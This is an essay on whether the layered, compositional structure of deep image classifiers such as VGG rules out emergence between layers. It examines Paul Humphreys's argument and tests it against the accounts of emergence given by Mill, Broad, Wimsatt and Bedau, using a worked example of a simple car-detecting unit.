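# Compositional structure in deep image classifiers and the question of emergence between layers

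## How image classifiers are layered, and what "compositional" can mean

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of categories. A deep neural network is a long chain of simple numerical operations whose settings are learned from examples. In 2012, one of these networks almost halved the error rate in the ImageNet competition, which involved sorting web photographs into 1,000 categories. Computer vision researchers soon replaced most of their hand-designed methods with deep networks, especially convolutional networks, whose layers apply the same small learned filters at every position of the layer below.

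Reviews and textbooks commonly describe successive layers as representing increasingly complex features, with edges combining into shapes, shapes into parts, and parts into objects. The philosopher Paul Humphreys, in *Conceptual Emergence and Neural Networks*, argued that this compositional structure undermines the impression that something emergent happens from layer to layer. His argument depends partly on what "emergent" means and partly on what trained networks in fact compute.

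### From pixels to scores

Simonyan and Zisserman (2014), in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*, described a family of classifiers called VGG. Hadji and Wildes (2018), in *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?*, call it the first and simplest of the many deep designs that followed the winner of the 2012 ImageNet competition, which makes it a good example. A VGG network takes a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, with three values per pixel, so its input is a list of 150,528 numbers. It outputs 1,000 scores, one for each category, and a last step (soft-max) turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to one.

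Classifying images is hard because similarity between pixels is a poor guide to category. The *Nature* review *Deep Learning* (LeCun, Bengio and Hinton, 2015) gives the example of the Samoyed, a white dog that looks like a wolf. Two photographs of Samoyeds in different poses and settings may have very little in common pixel by pixel, while photographs of a Samoyed and a white wolf in the same pose on similar backgrounds may be nearly identical. A classifier has to ignore the large differences and detect the small ones. A single weighted sum of the pixel values cannot do that, so classifiers use many layers.

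Training sets the adjustable numbers inside the layers. A training program shows the network labelled photographs (1.3 million in the case of VGG), measures how far the scores are from the correct label, and shifts each number slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The labels apply only to the final output, and nobody specifies what the layers in between should respond to.

### One layer, step by step

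Take one filter in the first layer, and for simplicity a grey image. The filter covers a window of 3 by 3 pixels and holds nine numbers, its weights. The layer multiplies each pixel value in the window by the corresponding weight, adds up the products, and adds one more number, the bias:

z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₉x₉

The filter then moves along by one pixel and computes the sum again with the same weights, repeating this until it has covered the whole image.

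Suppose each row of the filter reads −1, 0, 1 and the bias is −1. Black pixels have the value 0 and white pixels the value 1. At a boundary where the window's left and middle columns are black and its right column is white, the weighted sum is 3, and the bias reduces it to 2. On a plain white area, the positive and negative weights cancel, leaving only the bias of −1. At a boundary where only the left column is white, the result is −4.

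The next operation is rectification, which sets negative values to zero and leaves the rest unchanged: f(z) = max(0, z). The three results become 2, 0 and 0. The filter now gives a positive number where the image goes from dark to light, left to right, and zero at the other two places, which makes it a crude detector of one kind of vertical edge.

A unit is one channel of a layer, which is the output of one such filter across the whole image. Its activation at each position is a number that measures how strongly the unit's pattern is present there. The pattern is called a feature. A feature may also belong to a direction, which is a fixed weighted mixture of several units' activations, and some units respond to several unrelated patterns, so units and features do not always correspond one to one.

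Units in the second layer do the same arithmetic as those in the first, but on the first layer's outputs. The first layer of VGG has 64 units, so a 3 by 3 filter in the second layer has 3 × 3 × 64 = 576 weights, one for every first-layer unit at each of nine neighbouring positions. If networks build wholes out of parts, they do so through these weights. A positive weight means that the presence of a first-layer feature at that position counts as evidence for the new feature, and a negative weight means that it counts as evidence against. Tabernik, Kristan and colleagues (2016), in *Towards Deep Compositional Networks*, similarly interpret the signs as requirements that a lower feature be present or absent.

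Without rectification, a hundred layers could compute nothing that a single layer couldn't, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum.

VGG also applies pooling after some of its layers, which divides each unit's grid of activations into 2-by-2 blocks and keeps only the largest number in each. Pooling halves the width and height of the grid and makes the output less sensitive to small shifts, since a feature that moves by one position often stays in the same block. Five rounds of pooling reduce the 224 by 224 grid to 7 by 7. Three final layers, whose units take input from every position, produce the scores.

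### How later units come to cover larger structures

The receptive field of an activation is the region of the input image that can affect it. For a first-layer unit with a 3 by 3 filter, this region is 3 pixels wide. A second-layer unit takes input from three neighbouring first-layer positions in each direction, whose overlapping windows span 5 pixels. Each further 3 by 3 layer adds two pixels, so a unit in layer L has a receptive field 2L + 1 pixels wide.

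At that rate, the 13 convolutional layers of the 16-layer VGG network would reach only 27 pixels, too few to cover most objects in a 224-pixel photograph. Pooling speeds up the growth, because after each round one step on the grid corresponds to twice as many pixels in the image. With pooling, the receptive field is 5, 14, 40, 92 and 196 pixels wide at the end of each of the network's five convolutional blocks. An early unit can therefore respond to an edge or a patch of texture but not to a whole dog, whatever its weights are, while a late unit's receptive field is large enough to contain the dog.

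These figures are upper limits. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, showed that pixels near the centre of the field affect the output much more than pixels at the edge, because more paths connect them to it. In a stack of three 3 by 3 layers, 49 paths lead to the output from the central pixel and only one from each corner. For simplified networks, they proved that the influence of pixels falls off from the centre roughly like a bell curve. They also proved that the width of this curve grows only with the square root of the number of layers, while the full receptive field grows in proportion to that number. Part of their analysis concerns networks with random weights, and even an untrained network has small receptive fields in its early layers and large ones in its later layers.

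Growing receptive fields make it possible for layers to progress from edges to objects, and they guarantee that the first layer responds only to small features. They don't determine what a late unit detects within its 196-pixel receptive field. The unit might respond to a dog's head with the eyes, ears and muzzle in their places, or it might just as well respond to a patch of fur anywhere in the region.

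Depth helps accuracy even when the receptive field is held fixed. Simonyan and Zisserman took one of their networks and replaced each pair of 3 by 3 layers, which had a rectification after each layer, with a single 5 by 5 layer that covers the same region. The shallower network's error rate was 7% higher. The comparison doesn't show whether the first layer in each pair computes anything a person would call a part.

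### The textbook story as a hypothesis

LeCun and colleagues give the best-known account of this hierarchy in their 2015 review. They write that first-layer features typically register edges at particular orientations and places, the second layer detects motifs made of edges, the third may assemble motifs into parts of familiar objects, and later layers would detect objects as combinations of those parts. Their wording becomes more cautious for later layers, moving from "typically" to "may" to "would". In *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, Räz (2023) describes a similar progression in a classifier of cats, dogs and cows, from colours and textures to eyes, ears and fur, and then to animals. He calls this a "well-known story" and treats the methods for looking inside networks as attempts to verify it.

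Hadji and Wildes are similarly reserved. They report the sequence from edges to parts to whole objects as a view that people in the field advocate, and they list limited understanding of what networks have learned among the approach's main shortcomings. Three years later, in *Deep Learning for AI*, Bengio, LeCun and Hinton (2021) still state the central claim as a belief that deep networks excel because features in one layer combine in many different ways into more abstract features in the next. The story has meanwhile become standard background. *Lightweight Multi-Scale Feature Extraction with Fully Connected LMF Layer* (2025), an engineering paper on picking out the most conspicuous object in an image, mentions only in passing that shallow layers capture fine detail and deep layers capture meaning.

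Part of the story's appeal is that it seems to match the structure of the world. The 2015 review argues that many natural signals are hierarchies, in which edges form motifs, motifs form parts and parts form objects, and that deep networks exploit this. The premise is plausible, but a classifier can recognize dogs without representing their heads, legs or tails if something easier to compute, such as fur texture or a typical background, gives the right label often enough.

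### Three senses of "compositional"

Much confusion comes from the word "compositional", which people apply to these networks in at least three senses.

Functional composition is the mathematical sense. Write f₁ for the operation of the first layer, f₂ for that of the second, and so on up to the last layer L. The whole network is then

f = f_L ∘ … ∘ f₂ ∘ f₁

where the small circle means that each function applies to the output of the function on its right. This is true of every deep network, trained or not. Fill all the weights with random numbers and the classifications become worthless, but the equation still holds. Some later designs complicate the picture slightly. In a residual network, or ResNet, each block adds its result to a copy of its own input, so low-level information can travel upward almost unchanged, and one layer need not correspond to one rung of the ladder. The network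 is a composition of functions all the same.

The textbook account relies on part-whole composition, in which the network computes a feature for a whole from features for its parts and their arrangement. For a dog's head, some earlier units or directions must respond to ears, eyes and muzzles, the head feature must get its value from them, and that value must drop when the same parts appear in the wrong places. Any of these conditions can fail while the others hold. The third is the least certain to hold, since pooling is designed to discard some information about position, and Tabernik and colleagues mention the lack of precise spatial relations between high-level parts as a longstanding criticism of convolutional networks.

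The same paper shows how much the functional and part-whole senses can differ. It accepts that stacked weights are compositions of a kind, but objects that they have no explicit structure, and it introduces a filter that does. Each component of the filter has a definite position, spread and weight, so one can see where a lower-level feature should appear. The paper compares small three-layer networks with and without this filter. Both kinds reached slightly less than 70% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small images in ten categories, and 64 to 67% on pictures of kitchen objects. Networks this small are weak evidence about large ones, but the result is a reason not to infer part-whole composition just because a classifier works well.

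Semantic compositionality, a concept from the study of language, means that the meaning of a complex expression is determined by the meanings of its parts and how they are combined. Someone who knows the words "white" and "wolf" and the grammar of adjectives can understand "white wolf" on first hearing. A standard classifier's output lacks this structure. "White wolf" is an ImageNet category with its own output channel, which the network does not build from separate output channels for "white" and "wolf". In a comment under his post, Humphreys wondered whether the compositionality of language carries over to images. He noted that covering part of an object can make a machine fail suddenly, while people recognise half-hidden objects easily.

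Of the three, only part-whole composition is an empirical claim about trained image classifiers. Functional composition follows from how engineers build the networks, so no experiment could refute it. Semantic compositionality is a property of languages, and applying it to a network would first require assigning meanings to the network's features and finding rules by which they combine. One has to examine a given network to learn whether it computes its dog feature from features for parts of dogs. The answer may differ between networks, layers and categories, and the dog feature may well depend only partly on features for parts.

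### Two uses of "emerge"

Machine-learning researchers say a feature emerges when it appears through training although nobody labelled it or built it in. Räz uses the word this way. If a network trained only on the labels "cat", "dog" and "cow" ends up with a unit for ears, the ear feature is emergent in the learning sense. This is a fairly modest claim about where the feature came from.

Philosophers usually use "emergent" in a stronger sense, for a phenomenon that depends on a base yet is novel and in some sense autonomous from it. Emergence in the learning sense happens during training, as the weights change. The philosophical question about layers is whether, when a network with fixed weights processes a single image, the third layer, say, contains something novel and autonomous relative to the second. An ear feature could be emergent in the learning sense and still be a transparent combination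 of curves and fur textures, which a philosopher would not call emergent. The discovery that networks acquire unlabelled features therefore does not settle the philosophical question.

### What kinds of evidence could decide

Researchers can test for part-whole composition in several ways. Images that strongly activate a unit suggest what it responds to, but not how the network computes the response. Researchers can also compare units with photographs whose parts people have outlined and named, and count how many units match one of those parts. They have to examine the weights between layers to learn whether a feature for a whole draws on features for its parts. Disabling units, or covering and rearranging pieces of an image, tests whether the final classification depends on the parts and their arrangement. Mathematical theory and synthetic data built from known parts can show under what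 conditions training finds a hierarchy. Networks trained without labels help determine whether features for parts depend at all on the categories that people chose.

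## The case for emergence between layers, and Humphreys's reply

Paul Humphreys (1950–2022) was a philosopher of science at the University of Virginia. *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor* counts him among the unsung heroes of his field's turn towards models and simulations. His argument about neural networks takes up a few paragraphs in the last of four posts he wrote for the Brains Blog on successive days. The posts present his book *Emergence* (Oxford University Press, 2016), and the first, *1. Transformational Emergence*, also cites a journal article from that year, so the series dates from 2016 at the earliest. It is probably not much later, because the image systems mentioned in the discussion under the last post date from the middle of the decade.

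### Three families of emergence

Humphreys (2008), in *Computational and conceptual emergence*, sorted accounts of emergence into three families. Ontological emergence is an objective part of the world rather than a result of gaps in people's knowledge or the concepts they use. Inferential emergence concerns which facts people can derive from others, and includes weak emergence, which is based on the need to simulate a system. Conceptual emergence occurs when people must introduce a different representational apparatus to understand or effectively represent a phenomenon. Someone could track every car on a motorway and still need the concept of a traffic jam to explain why the cars slow down.

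Emergence in any of these families can be synchronic or diachronic. In synchronic emergence, the base and the emergent thing exist at the same time, as a brain and a mind do. In diachronic emergence, one thing arises from another over time. Humphreys thought philosophers had paid too much attention to synchronic cases, and he chose convolutional networks as a diachronic example of conceptual emergence.

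He also insisted that emergence is a relation between two things. In a comment under *3. Two Types of Fundamentality*, he wrote that the form is always "B emerges from A". Asking whether a network's dog feature is emergent is therefore too vague. The question has to specify whether the feature emerges from the layer below, the pixels, or the untrained network, and the answers may differ.

### Why layers look emergent

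Humphreys gives four reasons why a convolutional network seems to be the kind of system in which emergence occurs. Its layers correspond to the levels in synchronic accounts of emergence but are ordered in time, since the network computes its fifth layer only after its fourth. Each layer has novel representations, such as edges where there were only pixels before. Each layer depends on the content of the previous one. Finally, one can regard the representation at each layer as autonomous.

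He doesn't explain what autonomy means here, and it is the least obvious of the four. One plausible reading is that many different arrays of pixels produce the same activations in a given layer, because rectification and pooling discard information. In a network without shortcut connections, the layers above it then respond identically to all those images, so one could describe what those layers do without mentioning pixels.

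### Explicit, implicit, transparent and opaque

Humphreys replies to this impression by distinguishing representations in two ways. A representation is explicit if people can tell what it refers to without transforming it, and implicit if they have to transform it first. It is transparent if people can scrutinise, interpret and understand it, and opaque if they can't. He gives an example of each combination.

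| | Transparent | Opaque |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | The axioms of arithmetic | Hieroglyphics before the discovery of the Rosetta Stone |
| Implicit | The content of an encrypted message | A sinogram |

A sinogram is the raw record of a CT scanner, which sends X-rays through the body from many directions and measures how much the tissue absorbs along each line. If f(x, y) is the absorption at one point of a slice through the body, the value recorded for direction θ and offset s is the total along one line:

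p(θ, s) = the integral of f over the line x cos θ + y sin θ = s

The sinogram plots these totals, with direction on one axis and offset on the other. A single dense spot appears at a different offset for each direction and so traces a wave, and a whole slice produces many overlapping waves. The inverse Radon transformation recovers f from p, giving a picture of the slice. In Humphreys's terms, it turns an opaque implicit representation into a transparent explicit one. He adds in a footnote that he had heard expert radiographers can read some sinograms directly, so opacity depends partly on the viewer.

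He thought the inner layers of early convolutional networks were like the sinogram in this respect. The transformation he had in mind was the deconvolutional network, a method that Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus published in 2013 for mapping a layer's activations back to pixels. He wrote that it lets us see that the first layer takes in pixels and represents edges, and the next takes in edges and represents combinations of edges.

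The analogy is imperfect. Physicists know how a scanner produces a sinogram, so they can derive the inverse mathematically, and a surgeon can check whether the tumour in the picture is there. Researchers have no comparable way to check directly what a unit represents.

### The argument in three premises

The reply itself is only a few sentences long. Its premises can be set out as follows:

1. Readability: a suitable transformation turns the opaque, implicit representations inside a network into transparent, explicit ones.
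2. Composition: read in this way, the representations in each layer consist of representations from the layer below.
3. Undermining: composition of this kind undermines the original impression that something emergent happens from layer to layer.

To support readability, an experiment has to show that the pictures reflect what the trained units respond to. At a minimum, the pictures should change when someone replaces the trained weights with random ones, and they should allow people to predict which new photographs will activate a unit. Räz (2022), in *Emergence of Concepts in DNNs?*, a philosopher's review of such methods, concludes that our ability to identify concepts in networks is "severely limited". The word "representation" also raises a difficulty. *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* (2023) separates a relational sense, in which one thing stands for another, from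 a functional sense that fits patterns of activation in networks and brains. A unit could be useful to a classifier whenever a wheel is in view without standing for wheels in the relational sense.

Besides pictures, the composition premise needs evidence from the weights between layers and from tests that remove or rearrange the parts. Humphreys describes only the first two layers in any detail and then generalises to the rest. He claims to find "an important element of compositionality" rather than composition throughout. Functional composition can't support the premise, because untrained networks have it too.

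Experiments can't establish the undermining premise, because it depends on what emergence requires. Humphreys says little in its defence. He can't think that explaining a feature is enough to dispel its emergence, though he might seem to when he contrasts the detailed study of successive layers with abstract dependency relations, which he thinks leave the connections mysterious. In *2. The Origin of the Universe Argument*, he counts the decay of a muon (a short-lived particle) as emergence even though physicists understand the process well. The new particles arise from the muon, are autonomous from it and have different properties. Since a muon has no constituents, its decay is not a separation into components. Having parts in the layer below must therefore be what counts against the emergence of the network's features, and understanding the network is only how people find out that they have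 such parts.

The conclusion is also modest. The impression of emergence has lost its support, but the network might still be emergent for some other reason.

### Humphreys's own doubts

Humphreys himself raised the most serious objection to readability, which is that the transparent representations may be artefacts of the transformations that produce them. He called this an open question and asked readers for help. A commenter, David Duffy, thought they probably were artefacts. He compared networks with simpler statistical methods such as principal components analysis, which rewrites data as a few weighted mixtures and can be reversed to recover the original data exactly. Humphreys agreed that a well-understood inverse makes those methods transparent and did not consider them candidates for emergence, but deep networks seemed to him less straightforward. According to a footnote to the post,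 there was no general agreement on how to interpret what convolutional networks do.

If the pictures are artefacts, the composition premise is weakened too, because Humphreys relied on the same transformations to reveal the composition. An edge-like picture at one layer and a picture of joined edges at the next would reflect only how the method generates pictures.

His doubt about occlusion bears directly on composition, since sudden failures on half-hidden objects might mean that composition is less stable in images than in language. A listener who misses a syllable of "white wolf" can still understand the phrase, while a classifier may fail to recognize a wolf when a branch hides its muzzle. But a network that required eyes, ears and a muzzle to build a head would also fail when one of them was missing. Occlusion failures could therefore come from overly rigid composition as easily as from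 a lack of composition.

Humphreys argues that composition rules out emergence, but he immediately added that a failure of compositionality is not sufficient for emergence. A "dog" unit that responded only to the amount of fur texture anywhere in its receptive field, for example, would not be composed of features for a dog's parts, but it would not be emergent either. Experiments that find no part-whole composition would therefore remove Humphreys's reason for rejecting emergence without providing a reason to accept it.

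Humphreys's third doubt concerned systems that describe images in words, which Duffy had mentioned. He found it unsurprising that their inner representations match human concepts, partly because people train them on databases such as ImageNet and partly because most of them have to produce output that people can use. He suggested that a more interesting case would be an unsupervised network with compositional representations, where those in the inner layers did not correspond in any natural way to existing linguistic concepts but researchers could still give them a stable interpretation. He knew of no such system and asked Duffy to tell him of any.

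Humphreys didn't say why this would be interesting, but his definitions suggest a reason. People would need a new vocabulary to understand such a network, and he defines conceptual emergence by the need for a new representational apparatus. Yet the network's features would be composed of simpler ones, which according to his reply counts against emergence. He would have to choose between his definition and the premise that this kind of composition undermines emergence.

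### Representational opacity

Elsewhere Humphreys was much less optimistic about reading networks. He had long used the term "epistemic opacity" for computer simulations. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (Ratti, 2026) quotes a 2011 definition, in which a process is essentially opaque to someone if that person's nature makes it impossible to know all its epistemically relevant elements. *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs* (Schliesser, 2026) defines opacity more practically, as the inability of whoever must decide to survey the steps from input to output in time, and leaves open whether the obstacle is physical or merely one of cost. The difference matters a good deal for the readability premise, because better tools may remove an obstacle of cost but not one that lies in human nature.

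Alvarado and Humphreys (2017), in *Big Data, Thick Mediation, and Representational Opacity*, extended the idea to the content of representations. They argued that opaque representations have features that match no familiar linguistic concept, which raises the question of whether some of them are permanently unknowable. Humphreys returned to this in *Why Automated Science Should Be Cautiously Welcomed*, a 2020 chapter in a volume edited by Bertolaso and Sterpetti, and in *Epistemic Opacity and Epistemic Inaccessibility* (2021). According to Ratti's account of these works, the computer, not its makers, constructs the details of the inner representations, which may refer to aspects of reality that people cannot interpret. These representations are implicit, and often nobody knows the inferences that would make them explicit. They are also distributed, so many units help represent one feature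 and each unit helps represent many.

Ratti takes Humphreys to hold that machine learning makes scientists lose control of their own work, and he replies that a model's opacity obstructs only some scientific goals. Cancer researchers who want to sort tumours into types, for example, can check a model's output against clinical and laboratory measures without understanding how the model works. Ratti adds that people choose the data, the measures of success and the balance between false alarms and missed tumours, so opacity affects only one part of the system. He concedes that the tools also constrain scientists by steering them towards prediction and away from explanation.

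None of this supports the readability premise, because Ratti largely accepts that the representations are opaque. His account of mechanistic explanation, a goal that opacity does obstruct, is more relevant here. To get such an explanation from a model, biologists would have to identify what its components correspond to and then understand how they are related. These tasks closely resemble what readability and composition require of an image network. Ratti calls them impossible for the large models used in cancer genomics, and in an earlier version of the chapter he singled out the second as especially so. Image networks may be easier, since people already know what eyes and wheels look like, but whether a dog feature is built from features for parts is still an explanatory question that can't be answered by showing that the network predicts well.

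The later view does not outright contradict the earlier argument. The post claims only that "certain kinds" of opaque representations can become transparent, and the 2017 essay asks whether "some" may stay unknowable. The two texts may also be close in date, so a change of mind is not the obvious explanation for the difference. But the later view does limit where the argument applies, because if nobody can read a layer, nobody has seen that it is composed of the layer below.

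Distribution further weakens the evidence Humphreys had. If a feature is spread over many units, a picture of one unit doesn't show the feature, and a search for parts among single units may miss real composition or find composition that isn't there.

However, composition doesn't depend on anyone's ability to interpret it, so a feature without a name could still be built from other unnamed features. Opacity therefore removes evidence against ontological emergence but isn't evidence for it. Conceptual emergence, by contrast, concerns what people need in order to understand something. If people can understand the inner layers only with concepts they don't yet have, that is close to what Humphreys meant by the term, and the later work supports the impression that the post was meant to undermine.

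### Claims that visual categories emerge

Some philosophers say that visual categories emerge in networks. López-Rubio gives the fullest defence of this view in *Throwing light on black boxes*, published in *Synthese*. His main evidence is that networks trained to label scenes as, for example, "bedroom" or "park" contain units that respond to beds, cars or trees, although these objects are not among the labels. He concludes that such categories are intrinsic to the images and do not depend on language or human hints.

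He uses "emergence" for complex behaviour that arises when simple subsystems interact. The units in different layers have the same structure, and nothing in a unit directs it towards beds or trees, so the category must come from how the units interact. He also claims structural unpredictability, meaning that nobody could infer from the principles of neural computation that these units exist, since the training goal refers only to whole scenes.

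This argument mainly describes emergence in the learning sense and adds a claim about unpredictability. That claim is weaker than it looks, because bed detectors might still be derivable from the goal, the photographs and the training procedure together, even though the goal doesn't mention beds. Detecting beds is a fairly obvious way to recognise bedrooms. The argument therefore leaves open whether one layer of a trained network is emergent relative to the layer below.

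López-Rubio's evidence also can't provide the test case Humphreys asked for. López-Rubio takes a deliberately undemanding notion of a concept from Buckner's *Empiricism without Magic* and defines a natural visual category as a class of visual stimuli whose concept is useful for human thought. The procedure he relies on compares units with image regions that people have outlined and named. A unit with a stable pattern would therefore not count if no human language had a word for that pattern.

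He partly agrees with Humphreys about composition. He writes that networks grasp high-level categories by composing low-level details, but he thinks the categories are too complex to be simple combinations of geometric features. He also cites earlier work as reason for caution, noting that a network's representation of a high-level category need not contain interpretable representations of its parts, and that networks with some other architectures learn the same tasks without acquiring high-level categories.

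## Which kinds of emergence composition rules out

One can test Humphreys's premise that composition undermines the impression of emergence against the main definitions of emergence. This is easier with a unit so simple that nobody could dispute any fact about it.

### A unit for cars

Suppose a layer contains a window detector W and a wheel detector L, and each gives 1 where its pattern is present and 0 where it is absent. A unit in the next layer takes input from both detectors at two positions, top and bottom, and computes

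C = ReLU(W_top + L_bottom − W_bottom − L_top − 1)

ReLU, short for "rectified linear unit", is the usual name for rectification.

| What the image contains | Sum before rectification | Output C |
|---|---|---|
| Window above wheel | 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 | 1 |
| Window at the top, no wheel | 1 − 1 = 0 | 0 |
| Wheel at the bottom, no window | 1 − 1 = 0 | 0 |
| Wheel above window | −1 − 1 − 1 = −3 | 0 |
| Windows and wheels at both positions | 1 + 1 − 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 | 0 |

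The unit outputs 1 for only one of the 16 possible combinations of the four detector values, the one with a window at the top, a wheel at the bottom and nothing else. Real units output graded values and have hundreds of weights, but this unit meets every condition for part-whole composition, so if composition rules out emergence in any case, it should do so in this one.

### Adding up separate effects

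The oldest of the definitions comes from *Of the Composition of Causes*, a chapter of John Stuart Mill's *System of Logic*. Causes obey the "composition of causes" when their joint effect equals the sum of their separate effects. A body that one force pushes north and another pushes east ends up where it would have been if the forces had acted one after the other. Mill counts subtraction as a kind of addition, so a stream that fills a reservoir and a drain that empties it both have their full effect even if the water level stays the same. His main exceptions come from chemistry. Water shows no trace of the properties of hydrogen or oxygen, and Mill calls the laws of such combinations heteropathic. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties*, heteropathic laws correspond to the laws that later British philosophers called emergent.

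The sum inside the car unit obeys Mill's principle of the composition of causes. A window at the top always adds 1 and a wheel at the top always subtracts 1, whatever the other detectors give. The output doesn't obey it, because a window alone gives 0, a wheel alone gives 0, and the two together give 1. Mill says the principle fails in a similar threshold case, where some amount of heat makes a body expand, twice as much melts it, and three times as much decomposes it. By the letter of his definition, it also fails for the car unit's output.

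But Mill also thought that in heteropathic cases the laws governing the separate causes cease to hold and others replace them, whereas in the car unit a single formula covers all 16 combinations. The principle would also hold if one counted the sum as the effect and rectification as a later step. It is therefore unclear whether the car unit is heteropathic by Mill's definition, and the definition is a poor basis for a general claim about layers. Mill also allowed heteropathic effects to combine with one another by simple addition, so even if the principle clearly failed between two layers, it could still hold between the next two.

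### What one could deduce from the parts

In *Mechanism and Its Alternatives*, C. D. Broad (1925) defined emergence in terms of deduction instead of addition. In his definition, an emergent whole consists of parts A, B and C in some relation R, and has characteristic properties that nobody could deduce, even in theory, from complete knowledge of A, B and C in isolation or in wholes of other kinds. A mechanistic theory accepts all of this except the claim that the properties can't be deduced.

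Broad points out that deducing how a whole behaves from its parts always requires knowing both how the parts behave separately and the law by which their behaviours combine. Suppose two taps each deliver a known amount of water per minute. It doesn't follow logically that together they deliver the sum, because they might share a pipe, or one might run hot and the other cold, so that the volume changes when the water mixes. People overlook the need for a law of combination because they have already learned it from other cases. A person who has never seen a clock can predict how one will behave from its construction and the general mechanics of springs and wheels. But as far as Broad knew, no study of silver, chlorine or their other compounds would reveal the properties of silver chloride, so chemists had to examine silver chloride itself.

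Like the clock, the car unit is not emergent in Broad's sense. Its law of combination is to multiply, add and rectify, which an observer could learn from edge detectors in the first layer. Given the weights, the observer could then work out all 16 outputs without having seen the car unit active. The observer needs the weights because the same two detectors with other weights would make a unit for wheels above windows. Broad's definition allows this, since he always grants knowledge of how the parts are arranged, and the weights are part of that arrangement.

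The deduction used only functional composition, which every network has, so it supports Humphreys less than it seems to. A unit with random weights that responds to nothing anyone could name is just as deducible, and so is a unit that adds up fur texture. No layer of any such network is emergent in Broad's sense relative to the one below it, whether or not the network builds wholes from parts, and experiments on trained networks have no bearing on this. The network's size doesn't matter either, because Broad allows for overwhelming mathematical difficulty by imagining a "mathematical archangel" who does the calculations.

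The archangel deduces a number, and it is a further fact that the number indicates a car. Broad noticed a similar gap in chemistry. The archangel could work out the structure of ammonia and its effects on the lining of the nose, but not its smell, because that would take an additional law connecting matter with sensations. The gap in the network is easier to close. If the archangel also knows that things with windows above wheels are usually cars, which is an ordinary fact about the world outside the network, he can deduce that the unit is a rough car detector.

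### Dependence on arrangement

William Wimsatt, a philosopher of biology, uses the word for something much more common. According to Wimsatt (2006), in *Aggregate, composed, and evolved systems*, a property of a system is emergent if it depends on how the parts are organised. Because parts can be organised in endlessly many ways, he defines the opposite, aggregativity, by four conditions:

1. Intersubstitution: the property stays the same when someone rearranges the parts or exchanges them for equivalent ones.
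2. Size scaling: when someone adds or removes parts, the property changes at most in amount.
3. Decomposition and reaggregation: the property stays the same when someone divides the system into groups of parts and puts it together again.
4. Linearity: the parts neither help nor hinder one another in producing the property.

A property is emergent if it fails any of these four conditions. Wimsatt thinks very few properties meet all four for every way of dividing a system into parts. Mass meets them, or very nearly does, because a lump of metal weighs the same however you cut and reassemble it.

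The car unit's response fails all four conditions. Exchanging the window and the wheel changes the output from 1 to 0. Adding a second window at the bottom also reduces the output to 0, whereas adding metal to a lump only makes it heavier. The window and the wheel cooperate, since the window affects the output only when the wheel is present.

Regrouping the inputs by part and adding the results can't reproduce the car unit's output. Suppose one unit handles the window inputs, another handles the wheel inputs, and a third adds their results. To match the car unit, the total must be 0 both when neither part is present and when only the window is, so the window's presence can't change the first unit's result. Likewise, the wheel's presence can't change the second unit's result. The total must then also be 0 when both parts are present, but the car unit gives 1.

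So the same unit is emergent for Wimsatt but not for Broad. Wimsatt sees no conflict between emergence and reduction, and gives the example of an electronic oscillator. A coil, a capacitor and a resistor don't oscillate separately, but they do when connected properly to a voltage source, and engineers can calculate the frequency from the properties of the parts.

Wimsatt takes from the biologist Richard Levins a distinction between aggregate, composed and evolved systems. In a composed system, such as an electronic circuit, one can fully specify each part by studying it in isolation, but the behaviour of the whole depends on how the parts are connected. The car unit fits this description. Wimsatt expects to find emergence in composed systems, so for him the inference from "composed" to "not emergent" is backwards. Part-whole composition requires that the arrangement of the parts matter, and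 that is enough to make a feature emergent in his sense.

Wimsatt's definition reverses what the experiments imply about emergence. A unit that averages fur texture over the whole image is close to aggregative, because shuffling patches of the image would hardly change the average. Trained networks contain little emergence of Wimsatt's kind if they mostly work like this, and a lot if they build wholes from arranged parts.

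Such tests are easy to misread, as Wimsatt shows with a row of amplifiers. Their total amplification is the product of their ratios, so in the ideal case their order makes no difference and the property looks aggregative. But if an engineer connects some of them in parallel, it matters which goes where. Ordinary photographs can hide a dependence on arrangement in the same way, because cars nearly always have their windows above their wheels. A unit that computes ReLU(W_top + W_bottom + L_top + L_bottom − 1) ignores arrangement, yet like the car unit it gives 1 for a normal car and 0 for a single window or wheel. Only an unusual image, such as one with the wheel above the window, distinguishes the two units.

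Trained networks may also resemble evolved systems more than composed ones. Levins wrote that the subsystems of an evolved system developed together, and that it can be hard to decide which parts are relevant. Training likewise adjusts all the layers together, and a feature may be spread over many units. Wimsatt's conditions apply only relative to a chosen division into parts, so the same activation may look aggregative under one division and emergent under another.

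### Weak emergence in a computation of fixed length

Under Mark Bedau's 1997 definition, which Baker quotes in *Emergence and Simulation*, a large-scale state of a system is weakly emergent if one can derive it from the system's small-scale dynamics and external conditions, but only by simulation. The standard example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. At each step, a living cell survives if it has two or three living neighbours, and a dead cell comes to life if it has exactly three. These rules are simple, but one generally has to compute every step to learn what a complicated pattern will look like after a thousand steps.

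In a classifier, the layers' operations are the dynamics, the photograph is the external condition, and the activation of a late unit is the large-scale state. A pass through the network always ends after a fixed number of layers, so the activation can always be derived by running them. It is weakly emergent if no method could derive it from the pixels with substantially less work than that.

The car unit and its two detectors are clearly not a case of weak emergence, which requires that the outputs be derivable only by simulation. Here the derivation is one line of arithmetic, and a table of 16 rows can list all the outputs. If this counted as weak emergence, so would every sum.

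A network without rectification has an exact shortcut from the pixels, because all its layers reduce to a single weighted sum, so nothing in it beyond that sum could be weakly emergent. Networks with rectification have no such general shortcut, although a particular network may have one that nobody has found. A table of answers wouldn't help, because somebody would have to run the network on every possible image to fill it in. VGG takes 150,528 input values, and if each can be any of 256 numbers, there are 256 to the power of 150,528 possible images.

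Part-whole composition might provide a shortcut. Someone who knows that a unit responds to windows above wheels can look at a photograph and predict the unit's output without computing any layers. To the extent that such predictions are accurate, composition counts against weak emergence, which experiments could test for, unlike emergence as Broad defines it. But the person uses their own visual system, so it is not obvious that the prediction takes less computation than running the network. A smaller program that produced the same activations would be better evidence against weak emergence.

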